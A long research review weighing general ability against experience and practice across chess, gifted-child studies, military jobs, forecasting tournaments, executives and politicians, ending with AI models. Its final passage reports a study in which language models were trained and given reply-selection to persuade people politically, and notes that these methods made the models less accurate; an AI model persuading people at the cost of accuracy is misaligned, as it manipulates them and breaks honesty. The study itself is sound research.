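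Wiesend tried the same method on 90 randomly chosen German players. Playing more games seemed to go with a much higher rating, but when he fitted a separate curve to each player, the effect disappeared among adults. He concluded that strong players play more because they enjoy winning. His data had no intelligence scores, so they cannot rule out that more intelligent players benefit more from practice. But they cast doubt on the assumption that the number of games measures what makes players better.

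His other arguments are less convincing. He noticed that the players' numerical scores had one peak near 98 and another near 126, and he attributed their correlation with rating to volunteers who wanted to learn their IQ. Two peaks do not by themselves produce a correlation. Volunteering would have to depend on both IQ and playing strength, which is possible, but he did not show that it did. He also complained that Hambrick had edited the paper despite having recently written an article with one of its authors. The journal found no clear sign of misconduct and left the paper unchanged.

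The evidence for the interaction is therefore only suggestive. A reanalysis that allowed for differences between individual players would help, but Vaci and colleagues did not release the data, citing the players' privacy.

### Attrition, opportunity and effort

Long studies lose participants, and those who reply may be more successful than those who do not. This is unlikely to explain the main SMPY results. Over 80% of the most able group answered the survey at about age 33. If half of those who answered had doctorates and nobody else did, at least 40% of the whole group would still have doctorates, compared with about 30% in the middle group. Attrition is a bigger problem in the chess study, which recruited people who were still playing and so missed those who had already quit.

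Opportunity is harder to rule out. In their ten-year follow-up of the top 1 in 10,000, Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) found that 95% had used some form of academic acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking college courses early. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted by a reader in a comment on Stewart-Williams's post, objected that SMPY's researchers therefore did not simply watch talented children grow up. A high score could have given a child opportunities that produced some of the later success.

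Evidence from the study suggests that this happened. Children who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than similarly able children who did not. Families choose whether a child skips a grade, so the skippers may also have been more ambitious. But opportunity and ability can work together, as practice and ability may in chess. In SMPY's summer programmes, where all the children had the chance to learn, those who had scored 500 or more could learn a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who had scored 700 or more could learn at least twice as much in that time.

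Effort remains largely unmeasured. Clynes writes that in SMPY, early ability affected achievement more than deliberate practice did, but the comparisons of top and bottom quarters did not include hours of practice. If the abler children also worked harder at mathematics, part of their advantage came from that work. Lubinski (2023) followed up exceptional men and women at age 50 and found that their priorities and how they divided their time had led them into different lives. The study's newer papers also cover topics other than the threshold. Lubinski (2026) lists a 2025 article on how participants look back on their education, as well as work in preparation on how parenthood affects their incomes.

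Even people with high ability had to learn their field. The mathematicians and engineers among them had spent many years in education and work by the time they earned tenure or a patent. But SMPY shows that, among people with similar qualifications, a difference in ability at 13 was still visible in their work more than 20 years later. Güllich and colleagues' finding that Nobel laureates often started slowly is compatible with this, since a high score at 13 can improve someone's chances without leading to early fame.

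## Workers and laboratory tasks: whether experience reduces the value of ability

The long studies of gifted children measured ability carefully but hardly measured experience, so they cannot show whether experience makes ability less useful. Data on ordinary jobs are better suited to this question. The United States military, for example, tests recruits' ability when they join, records how long they have served, and can have thousands of them demonstrate their work.

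### Ability and time in service

In 1980 the Department of Defense began a project to measure how well enlisted personnel did their jobs. It had previously judged its entrance test mainly by recruits' results in training, which depended heavily on written exams. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the researchers broke the tasks of each job into steps that an observer could see and score. Trained examiners then tested each person for six to eight hours.

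Marine riflemen, for example, had to find their way across country, give first aid, use a radio and fire live rounds. Their scores on a set of aptitude tests correlated at 0.51 with navigation but only 0.13 with live fire. The gap is partly due to the shooting scores being less reliable, but after correcting for that, the correlations are still about 0.60 and 0.19. So general ability can matter a great deal for one part of a job and very little for another.

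Across 23 jobs, the correlation between the entrance test and hands-on performance ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, with a median of 0.26. The military had already rejected the lowest scorers, and correcting for this range restriction raised the median to 0.38.

Hambrick and colleagues later obtained the data for 31 jobs and 10,088 people, and compared those with different lengths of service.

| Time in service | People | Correlation of entrance test with hands-on performance |
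|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

The correlation falls after the first year, by more than chance would explain, and then stays about the same, well above zero. The slogan about beginners is therefore partly right. In the project's original analysis of 23 jobs, the highest-scoring group of recruits did slightly better in their first year than the lowest-scoring group did after more than three years.

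The researchers also tested for an interaction between test score and time in service. They found a small negative one, meaning that a higher score made slightly less difference to the performance of people who had served longer. They called the interaction virtually nil. It explained 0.05% of the variance in performance, compared with 4.4% for the test score and 2.8% for experience.

That percentage makes the decline look smaller than it is. If the typical soldier in the data had served for two years, the researchers' equation implies that a soldier who scored 50 percentile points higher than another on the entrance test leads by about 5.6 points after one year of service, 4.8 after two and 3.8 after five, on a scale where the standard deviation is 10. The lead thus shrinks by about a third between the first year and the fifth. To vanish by the fifth year, it would have to shrink more than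 four times as fast, and a rate that high is far outside the margin of error.

In 2024 Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald published a meta-analysis of the same 31 jobs. The interactions between ability and experience were again close to zero, and there was no evidence that ability becomes a worse predictor as experience grows. Experience still mattered. In many Navy and Air Force jobs, time in service predicted performance better than the test score did, according to Riot IQ's *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable*, a summary by a company that sells intelligence tests.

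The main limitation is that these data mostly cover the early years of a career. About 59% of the people had served for two years or less, and only 18% for more than three. Hambrick and colleagues split the longest-serving group further, up to seven years and beyond, and the correlation rose again, but the groups were too small to draw much from this. The data also compare different people at different stages, so they miss those who had left. The National Research Council notes that more able recruits are less likely to make a career of the military because they have better opportunities elsewhere. If so, the long-serving group covers a narrower range of ability, and its correlation may understate how much ability still helps.

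### Longer careers and repetitive jobs

Schmidt, Hunter, Outerbridge and Goff (1988) covered a longer part of people's careers, studying 1,474 soldiers who worked as tank crewmen, tank repairmen, supply specialists or cooks. According to Hambrick and colleagues, the correlation between ability and performance on work samples stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 through the first five years. The correlation between ability and supervisors' ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, with no clear trend.

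After five years, the soldiers with lower scores seemed to catch up on most measures. This is the best hint in the military data of what Ericsson predicted, because these soldiers had served for an average of 9.5 to 13 years, depending on the job. But only one of the 12 interactions that the researchers tested was statistically significant, and it did not clearly fit that pattern. With 12 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time. Whether ability matters less after ten years remains open, since a moderate decline in its effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size divided among four jobs.

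Civilian records include more people with long careers. For his 1986 doctoral thesis, Michael McDaniel used a government database with test scores and supervisors' ratings for 16,058 workers. The correlation between ability and ratings fell somewhat with experience, but it was still 0.20, or 0.29 after correction, among people with more than ten years in the job.

Farrell and McDaniel (2001) used the same database to test Ackerman's theory that ability matters less with experience only when a task is consistent enough to become automatic. They had no direct measure of consistency, so they tried two substitutes. When they counted simple jobs as consistent, the correlation between intelligence and ratings fell with experience, as Ackerman would expect. When they counted jobs that require a high tolerance for repetition as consistent, the correlation rose slightly. Support for the theory depends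 on which substitute is better, and neither is very good. A job can be complex but full of routines, like much of accounting, or simple but unpredictable, like looking after small children. At the highest level of experience, the correlation between intelligence and ratings still averaged 0.25.

In older laboratory experiments, by contrast, Edwin Fleishman and others found that general abilities became less important as people practised tasks of perception and movement. To reconcile these findings, Hambrick and colleagues suggest that ability may stop mattering for the parts of a job that become routine but keep mattering for the rest. That would also explain why the correlation falls in the first year and then levels off, although nobody in the military project tested this directly.

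### How strong the link is

Psychologists have become much less confident about the size of the overall correlation between ability and job performance. For years the standard figure was 0.51, from a review by Schmidt and Hunter (1998), who called general mental ability the most valid predictor of performance and learning among people hired without experience in the job. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, questioned the evidence behind such figures. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the older research and reduced the estimate to 0.31.

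Sackett and colleagues later collected studies from this century. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), they report an average correlation between ability and performance of 0.16 across 153 samples and 40,740 people, or 0.22 after correction. The estimated share of the variance in performance that ability explains has therefore fallen from 26% in 1998 to about 5%.

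Much of the disagreement is about the corrections. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, correcting for their unreliability raises a correlation of 0.16 to 0.21, and few psychologists object to this kind of correction. Correcting for range restriction is more controversial. Suppose the test scores of a firm's employees are only two thirds as spread out as those of all applicants. The correlation among all applicants would then be about 0.31, not 0.21.

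Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had made this second correction far too freely. In most of the studies, the employer had not used the test to choose the participants, so there was little reason to think their scores varied much less than applicants' scores. Critics replied that ability tests are among the most common hiring tools, so many employees had probably passed a similar one. They also objected that the 2022 estimate did not account for differences in job complexity.

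Sackett seems to have the stronger argument about what researchers may assume without evidence, because a correction should rest on how a particular sample was chosen, and for many old studies nobody knows how that was done. His critics may still be right that the true figure is higher, because schools, employers and people's own choices sort workers by ability even without a test.

The choice of performance measure may matter as much as the corrections. In a large Army study, ability correlated at 0.15 with supervisor and peer ratings after correction for range restriction, but at 0.43 with technical proficiency before any correction. The proficiency measure included written job-knowledge tests, which favour people who are good at written tests. In all 13 Army and Marine jobs where researchers could compare written and hands-on tests, aptitude scores predicted the written results better.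 The median of 0.26 for hands-on tests is probably a fairer guide to how well ability predicts job performance than the low figures from ratings or the high ones from written tests.

How well people can do a job differs from how well they usually do it. Adding measures of personality and interests to the Army's ability tests improved predictions of effort, leadership and discipline, and the added measures were sometimes better predictors than any of the ability tests.

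The 2022 revision also changed the order of the predictors. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now come first. A piece with the same title from the research organisation HumRRO gives correlations with job performance of 0.40 for job knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for ability tests. Tests of what people have learned therefore predict performance at least as well as tests of general ability. But employers can use job knowledge tests only on applicants who have had a chance to learn the job, and the scores partly reflect how quickly those applicants learned it.

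A weak correlation can still be useful. Suppose one applicant in five would succeed in a job, and an employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants. Standard tables that Hambrick and colleagues reproduce show that 31% of those hired would succeed if the correlation were 0.20, and 52% if it were 0.50. The revisions thus remove much of the test's value to employers, but not all of it. They don't directly address the circumvention hypothesis, which is about whether the correlation falls as people learn, not how high it is on average.

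### Studies that measured knowledge and ability together

Time in a job is a crude measure of what someone has learned. A few researchers have instead measured knowledge or practice directly, as in the poker study described earlier. David Hambrick helped conduct three of the best-known of these studies, and the results of one went against his usual position.

In that study, published in 2012, 67 people with widely varying knowledge of geology had to map the bedrock of a real landscape. Bedrock is mostly hidden, so a geologist has to work out the structure underground from the few places where rock comes to the surface. People with higher visuospatial ability drew more accurate maps if they knew little geology, but the ability made no difference among those who knew a lot. Knowledge does seem to have replaced ability here, perhaps because an experienced geologist recognises a typical fold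 or fault and doesn't need to imagine it from scratch.

Meinz and Hambrick (2010), by contrast, found that working memory helped the most practised pianists about as much as it helped the others. They tested 57 pianists on sight-reading, which means playing a piece from the page without preparation. Deliberate practice accounted for 45% of the variance in performance and working memory for another 7.4%, and the two were almost unrelated. The poker study had the same result. In both, practice or knowledge predicted performance much better than ability did, but ability still improved the prediction.

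Researchers have done several similar studies with pilots. The table includes those that tested for an interaction.

| Task | People | Ability measured | Did it matter less to those with more expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping bedrock | 67 | Visuospatial ability | Yes |
| Keeping track of a flight situation | 50 | Working memory | Yes |
| Sight-reading piano music | 57 | Working memory | No |
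| Judging poker hands and related skills | 155 | Working memory | No |
| Recalling and understanding air traffic instructions | 182 | Working memory, speed and visuospatial ability | No |
| Communicating in the cockpit | 97 | Working memory, speed and attention | No |

Sohn and Doane's (2003) study of flight situations is the closest test of Ericsson's own theory. They tested how well 25 novice and 25 expert pilots could use long-term memory to hold information about flying, the skill that Ericsson and Kintsch thought lets experts get around the limits of working memory. Working memory predicted performance only in pilots who did poorly on this test. A similar study by the same researchers a year later gave less clear results. Spatial working memory correlated with performance at 0.52 among novices and 0.10 among experts, but with about 25 pilots in each group, even this difference was not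 statistically significant.

The air traffic study is larger and has the opposite result, although 96 of its 182 participants were not pilots. Ability explained 29% of the variance in how well people dealt with controllers' instructions, and expertise another 37%. Remembering a string of headings and altitudes strains anyone's working memory, so this may be one of the aviation tasks where expertise does least to overcome the limits of working memory.

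The evidence from surgery is the most confusing. In one study of a simulated operation, visuospatial ability correlated with skill at 0.39 among less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among more experienced ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. In another study, of a cutting task for keyhole surgery, the correlation was 0.50 in each of two groups of novices and 0.54 among experienced surgeons, though there were only 18 of the latter.

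Hambrick and colleagues count 15 relevant studies across these fields. Three support the idea that expertise reduces the effect of ability, ten do not, and two are mixed or unclear. This count is weaker evidence against circumvention than it looks, because a study can be among the ten just because it was too small to detect the effect. Suppose that among the 57 pianists, working memory had correlated at 0.5 with sight-reading in the less practised half and not at all in the more practised half. Comparing the two halves would detect this large difference only about half the time. The poker study, with 155 people, would detect it more than 90% of the time, so its result carries more weight.

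Small samples weaken the positive results too. With few participants, an interaction has to look large to be statistically significant, so the ones researchers find are often exaggerated or due to chance. Hambrick and colleagues judge that little can be concluded from this literature, including their own studies. A reasonable guess is that experience reduces the value of ability more in some tasks than in others. Knowledge may replace visuospatial ability in reading a landscape, where the same structures recur, but do much less to replace working memory in sight-reading music, where unfamiliar notes keep coming.

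### From competent workers to the best in a field

The job data are much stronger than the expertise studies, but the circumvention hypothesis is about the small minority of people who become excellent. Researchers who sort workers by years of service are comparing beginners with ordinary experienced workers, such as a soldier who has repaired tanks for six years but is still only an average repairman.

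Ericsson could also argue that most workers stop improving once they are good enough. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year works 9,000 hours in five years, nearly as many as the best Berlin violinists had spent practicing. But little of that time is deliberate practice, so in his view it would not build the mental mechanisms that replace general ability. This is a fair objection to using the military data against him, but it also means that his hypothesis has little bearing on most workers.

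The kind of job also matters. The National Research Council points out that hands-on tests were easy to score because entry-level enlisted jobs consist of specific, observable actions, and that such tests would not suit managerial or more intellectual jobs. On Schmidt and Hunter's account, slow learners should eventually catch up in a job made up of set procedures, but even in these enlisted jobs they had not fully done so after three years or more. They should be less likely to catch up in research or strategy, where there is always more to learn. This argument is theoretical, however, and would be more convincing if Farrell and McDaniel's two measures of consistency had agreed.

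*General mental ability in the world of work* presents evidence that ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and how well they perform in it. People at the top of a demanding profession have therefore passed through several rounds of selection related to ability, so range restriction should make the correlation between ability and performance lower among them than among soldiers.

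Some experts do not seem to have passed through such filters. Ceci and Liker (1986) found that 14 men who were very good at predicting the odds in horse races had an average IQ of 101, compared with 99 for 16 less expert racegoers. Psychologists have often cited this as proof that IQ is irrelevant to expertise. But when Detterman and Spry reanalysed the data, IQ correlated with picking the favourite at 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the others. Circumvention predicts the opposite pattern. With only 14 experts, the true correlation could be anything from about −0.2 to 0.7, so this case is weak evidence for either side. Two brain-imaging studies of elite Go players in Korea, with 16 and 17 participants, also found average IQs of about 93, some 8 points below the comparison groups. The players had about a year less schooling, which may have lowered their scores, but these samples suggest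 that a very high IQ is not necessary for excellence in every demanding game.

Scientists are a larger group whose work resembles the fields where elite performance matters most. Hambrick and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use to choose graduate students. Scores on the general part, which tests verbal and mathematical reasoning, correlated at 0.15 with how often other researchers later cited the person's work, and at 0.08 with how much research the person produced. Scores on the subject tests, which cover knowledge of a field such as chemistry, correlated at 0.20 and 0.17 with the same outcomes. Knowledge of the field was the better predictor of both, though not by much for citations. The correlations are low partly because universities had already rejected most applicants with poor scores.

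## Ability and experience in human forecasting, management and politics

Chess players usually learn within hours whether their moves worked. A minister who signs a treaty or a manager who enters a new market may wait years for the result, and people may still disagree about what caused it. Such fields often don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience, so experience could help less there than in chess. Political forecasting is a good test of this because researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known.

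### Political experts

Between 1987 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probability of events such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that many did worse than random guessing, and all did worse than simple rules such as assuming current trends would continue. Experts who drew on many small ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

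The "dilettantes" in Tetlock's main comparison also had doctorates and were simply forecasting outside their own area, according to the discussion under *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy. Many people misremember the study as showing that well-informed amateurs can match experts. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists. Specialist knowledge of a country or region therefore seems to have added little, but something that both groups had and the students lacked helped a great deal. It could have been general knowledge of politics, reasoning ability or both.

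### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five research teams. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues won it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and first spent about two hours on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

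The tournament used Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The 743 people studied in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) took part for two years and averaged 0.30, while giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53. The 100 people who were most accurate on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 least accurate for the rest of the two years, so luck cannot explain most of the difference between them.

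These results look much better than those of Tetlock's experts, but the task was easier to learn. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average, whereas some of the experts' forecasts were for five years ahead. The volunteers also saw their scores whenever a question closed.

The table shows how strongly several variables correlated with accuracy. The original correlations are with Brier scores, where lower is better, so their signs are reversed here.

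| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Fluid reasoning (Raven's) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Fluid reasoning and political knowledge predicted accuracy about equally well. Correcting for measurement error slightly narrows the small gap between them, raising the correlation with accuracy to 0.29 for fluid reasoning and to about 0.26 and 0.27 for the two knowledge tests. Fluid reasoning and political knowledge were almost unrelated among these volunteers, and each improved the prediction after accounting for the other. The volunteers' average score on one short reasoning test was close to that of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so both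 correlations might be higher in the general population.

The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so those two results are good evidence of cause and effect. The training took only about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common errors. This general knowledge about forecasting improved accuracy on questions about many different countries.

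Updating was the strongest predictor of accuracy, but much of its benefit probably came from having newer information. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, updating no longer predicted accuracy, while the other relationships remained strong. Tetlock has written that a commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a top forecaster roughly three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo could not find data for this claim or a definition of the commitment. In the published data, updating explains 24% of the variance in accuracy, and fluid reasoning explains 5%.

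### Whether fluid reasoning mattered less over time

The project also offers a rare test of the circumvention hypothesis that follows people as they gain experience. Raven's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50, so the share of variance explained fell from about 5% to 1%. A fall this large would arise by chance about once in 100 times, and the result was similar with the first and last 30 or 40 questions. This supports Ericsson better than most of the military data do, because nearly all the same people were compared at both points.

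Changes in the experiment could also explain this. About a third of the forecasters worked in teams in the first year and about half in the second, when the researchers dropped some experimental groups and reassigned their members. Team members shared news and explained their reasoning to one another, which would help less able members keep up even if their own knowledge didn't change. The questions also changed, and the later ones may have depended less on reasoning. The test covers only fluid reasoning, so it doesn't show whether knowledge became more important. Mellers and colleagues note that two years is far short of the 10,000 hours Ericsson had in mind.

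### The superforecasters

After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared the superforecasters' second-year Brier scores with those of other groups on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

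| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team members with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last week, when the outcome was often nearly clear. Sotala reports that the superforecasters had reached a score of 0.07 by the end of the second year, but that score covers only last-week forecasts. As a group, they showed no regression to the mean in their second year, and about 70% remained superforecasters from one year to the next.

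Superforecasters were clever, though not extraordinarily so. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report that the average superforecaster scored higher than about 80% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and the project's ordinary forecasters scored higher than about 70%. The difference in effort was much larger. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions in the year, compared with 61. They also had better teammates, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done alone.

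Sotala points out that the superforecasters had no particular expertise in the subject of most questions. One question was whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. The superforecaster Bill Flack did not know whether polonium could still be detectable after several years, so he looked into how the tests work and concluded that it could. He then listed the ways it might have got into the remains. Israel or a Palestinian rival might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each possibility, he researched what would have to be true.

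Flack used general knowledge, a good method and a few hours of research instead of years of specialist experience. This worked because other people had already published what he needed to know about polonium. Superforecasters are generalists in the subjects they forecast, but they become specialists in forecasting after hundreds of scored forecasts. Their success is evidence that someone can forecast well without experience of a particular country or topic, but not that raw ability is enough.

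### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Superforecasters are famous for beating professional analysts who had access to secret information. The claim goes back to a November 2013 newspaper column by David Ignatius. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages.

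The main evidence is a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues. It used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 to compare the Good Judgment Project's best method with a prediction market where analysts traded forecasts on a classified network. Prices in such a market stand for probabilities. On a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the project's method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, a difference of 34.7%.

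That method combined forecasts from a large pool of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 100%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts in that study. They add that a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the same method in the following year. This makes a superforecaster advantage plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

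The method of combining forecasts probably explains much of the 34.7%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the project's algorithm beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. When Goldstein and colleagues compared prediction markets from both groups, the volunteers did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

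Even a tie is surprising if classified information and professional experience improve forecasts much. But analysts usually specialise, and an expert on East Africa may have been guessing about the Russian rouble. Some may also have treated the market as a break from their real work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how analysts perform in their own fields. The consultancy's review found few fairer tests. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In an unpublished extension of a similar study, forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Technicalities and colleagues think experience may matter more in technical subjects such as machine learning, but with only 40% confidence.

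### Who becomes a chief executive or a politician

Forecasters only have to be right, but managers and politicians must also persuade other people to appoint, elect and follow them. Sweden has unusually good data on who succeeds, because for decades the military tested nearly all young men at about 18. The tests came long before the careers, so success could not have influenced the scores.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, linked the scores of more than a million men to later records of who ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's assessment of traits such as persistence and emotional stability. For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred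 managers had a better combination than this median but never ran a large company.

Swedish politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that politicians scored higher than the population they represented on cognitive ability and leadership potential, and that members of parliament scored higher than local councillors. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background does not explain all of their advantage.

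Higher ability therefore improves someone's chances of reaching a powerful position, but most people who get there are above average in ability, not exceptional. Extreme ability could still be useful to them. Very few people have it, many of those who do prefer other careers, and the studies measure who got the job, not how well they did it.

In *Intelligence and Leadership*, a meta-analysis of 151 samples, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) found that intelligence correlated with leadership at 0.21 after correction for measurement error, and at 0.27 after further correction for range restriction. The correlation was stronger when other people judged the leader's intelligence than when leaders took a test, probably in part because people assume that someone who acts like a leader is intelligent.

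Intelligence also predicted leadership better when leaders were under little stress. This fits a theory by the psychologist Fred Fiedler, who argued that stress stops leaders from using their intelligence well and makes them fall back on experience. If he was right, experience would matter most in a crisis, but because of the limits of human attention under pressure rather than because experience is valuable in itself.

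Very high intelligence may even make a leader seem less effective to colleagues. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers and asked their colleagues to rate how they led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that followers find it hard to understand someone who thinks very differently from them. If so, the best IQ for a leader would depend on the group, and a clever leader might avoid the problem by learning to explain things simply. However, the study measured colleagues' opinions of the managers rather than their teams' results, and few of the managers scored far above 120.

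### Founders and experience of an industry

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used US government records to study 2.7 million company founders. Their average age when the company started was 42. Among the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies, the average was 45, and a 50-year-old founder was nearly twice as likely as a 30-year-old to build one of these companies. Founders who had worked in the same narrow industry for at least three years were 85% more likely to build one than those with no relevant experience.

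Industry experience also seems to help established chief executives. In *How Do CEOs Matter?*, Custódio and Metzger (2013) studied companies that bought a business in a different industry. If the buyer's chief executive had once worked in that industry, the buyer's shares returned 1.2 to 2 percentage points more around the announcement, largely because the company negotiated a better deal. Someone could learn to judge what a business is worth from experience, or perhaps from good enough data.

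Neither study included ability scores, so the researchers could not compare the value of experience with that of intelligence. The people studied were also not a random sample. A 50-year-old with a good job may start a company only if the idea is unusually promising, while a 25-year-old has less to lose. This selection would make older founders look better even if they had learned nothing with age.

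Politics has less evidence of this sort, but term limits for American governors allow a useful comparison. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) compared first-term governors with second-term governors, all of whom were barred from running again. Economic growth was higher under the second-term governors. They had more experience, but voters had also chosen to keep them, so the difference could come from learning, selection or both.

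### Skill and access

A founder who has spent ten years in an industry knows more about it, but also has savings, a reputation and former colleagues who will help. These forms of access let a person use a skill, or get results without it, and tests of ability don't measure them. Studies that count years of experience usually measure skill and access together.

Researchers can separate the value of access from the value of knowledge when someone suddenly loses access but keeps the same knowledge. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by an average of 24% and stayed lower for a long time. They still knew just as much about how Congress works, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The remaining 76%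 could reflect skill, contacts with other people, or both.

Holding office also helps a party win the next election. In US House elections decided by a handful of votes, the winning and losing parties should have candidates of about equal ability and experience. Yet Lee (2008) calculated in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections* that the party that narrowly won was 40 to 45 percentage points more likely to win the next election than the party that narrowly lost.

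This distinction helps explain why generalists do better in forecasting than in government. Anyone can submit a forecast, and its score does not depend on who made it. But a newcomer with an excellent plan for a country's economy needs voters, allies and an office to carry it out. Access is also often the only way to get practice. A general can learn to command in war only after a government gives him an army, so skill and access tend to grow together even when skill alone decides the battles.

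## AI systems: general capability compared with training in a field

Psychologists can measure people's ability and experience but can rarely change either by much, whereas AI developers can change both in their systems. Developers can also train two copies of the same system on different material and compare the results, which researchers can't do with a person.

Most leading AI systems are general-purpose models. Developers first train them to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and code (pre-training), then teach them to hold conversations, follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Either stage can include training in a specific field.

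Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a model's general capability by combining its scores on many different tests, much as psychologists estimate g. Even the best models are stronger in some fields than in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. When models' overall scores are this close, they are a poor guide to which model is better at a particular kind of work.

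### The same model with different training

The most careful comparison of general capability with field-specific training is a study of political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that did not have the conversation.

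The researchers measured general capability roughly, by the amount of computation used to pre-train a model. They gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training, so the models differed mainly in size. Each tenfold increase in computation made these models 1.83 points more persuasive.

They then trained some models specifically to persuade. Teaching a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. Having a second model choose the replies worked better. The researchers trained this second model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive. Getting the same gain from size alone would take about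 18 times as much computation (10^(2.32/1.83) ≈ 18.5). With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, whose pre-training had taken about 50 times as much computation.

If those 56,283 conversations were of average length, they took about 8,400 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for a human canvasser. But much of what the second model learned may have been simple. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and choosing replies in this way increased the number of claims. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. One sentence of advice therefore increased persuasiveness about as much as thousands of hours of experience, although the researchers had to run an experiment to find out which advice worked. The methods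 that made models more persuasive, including this advice, also tended to make them less accurate.

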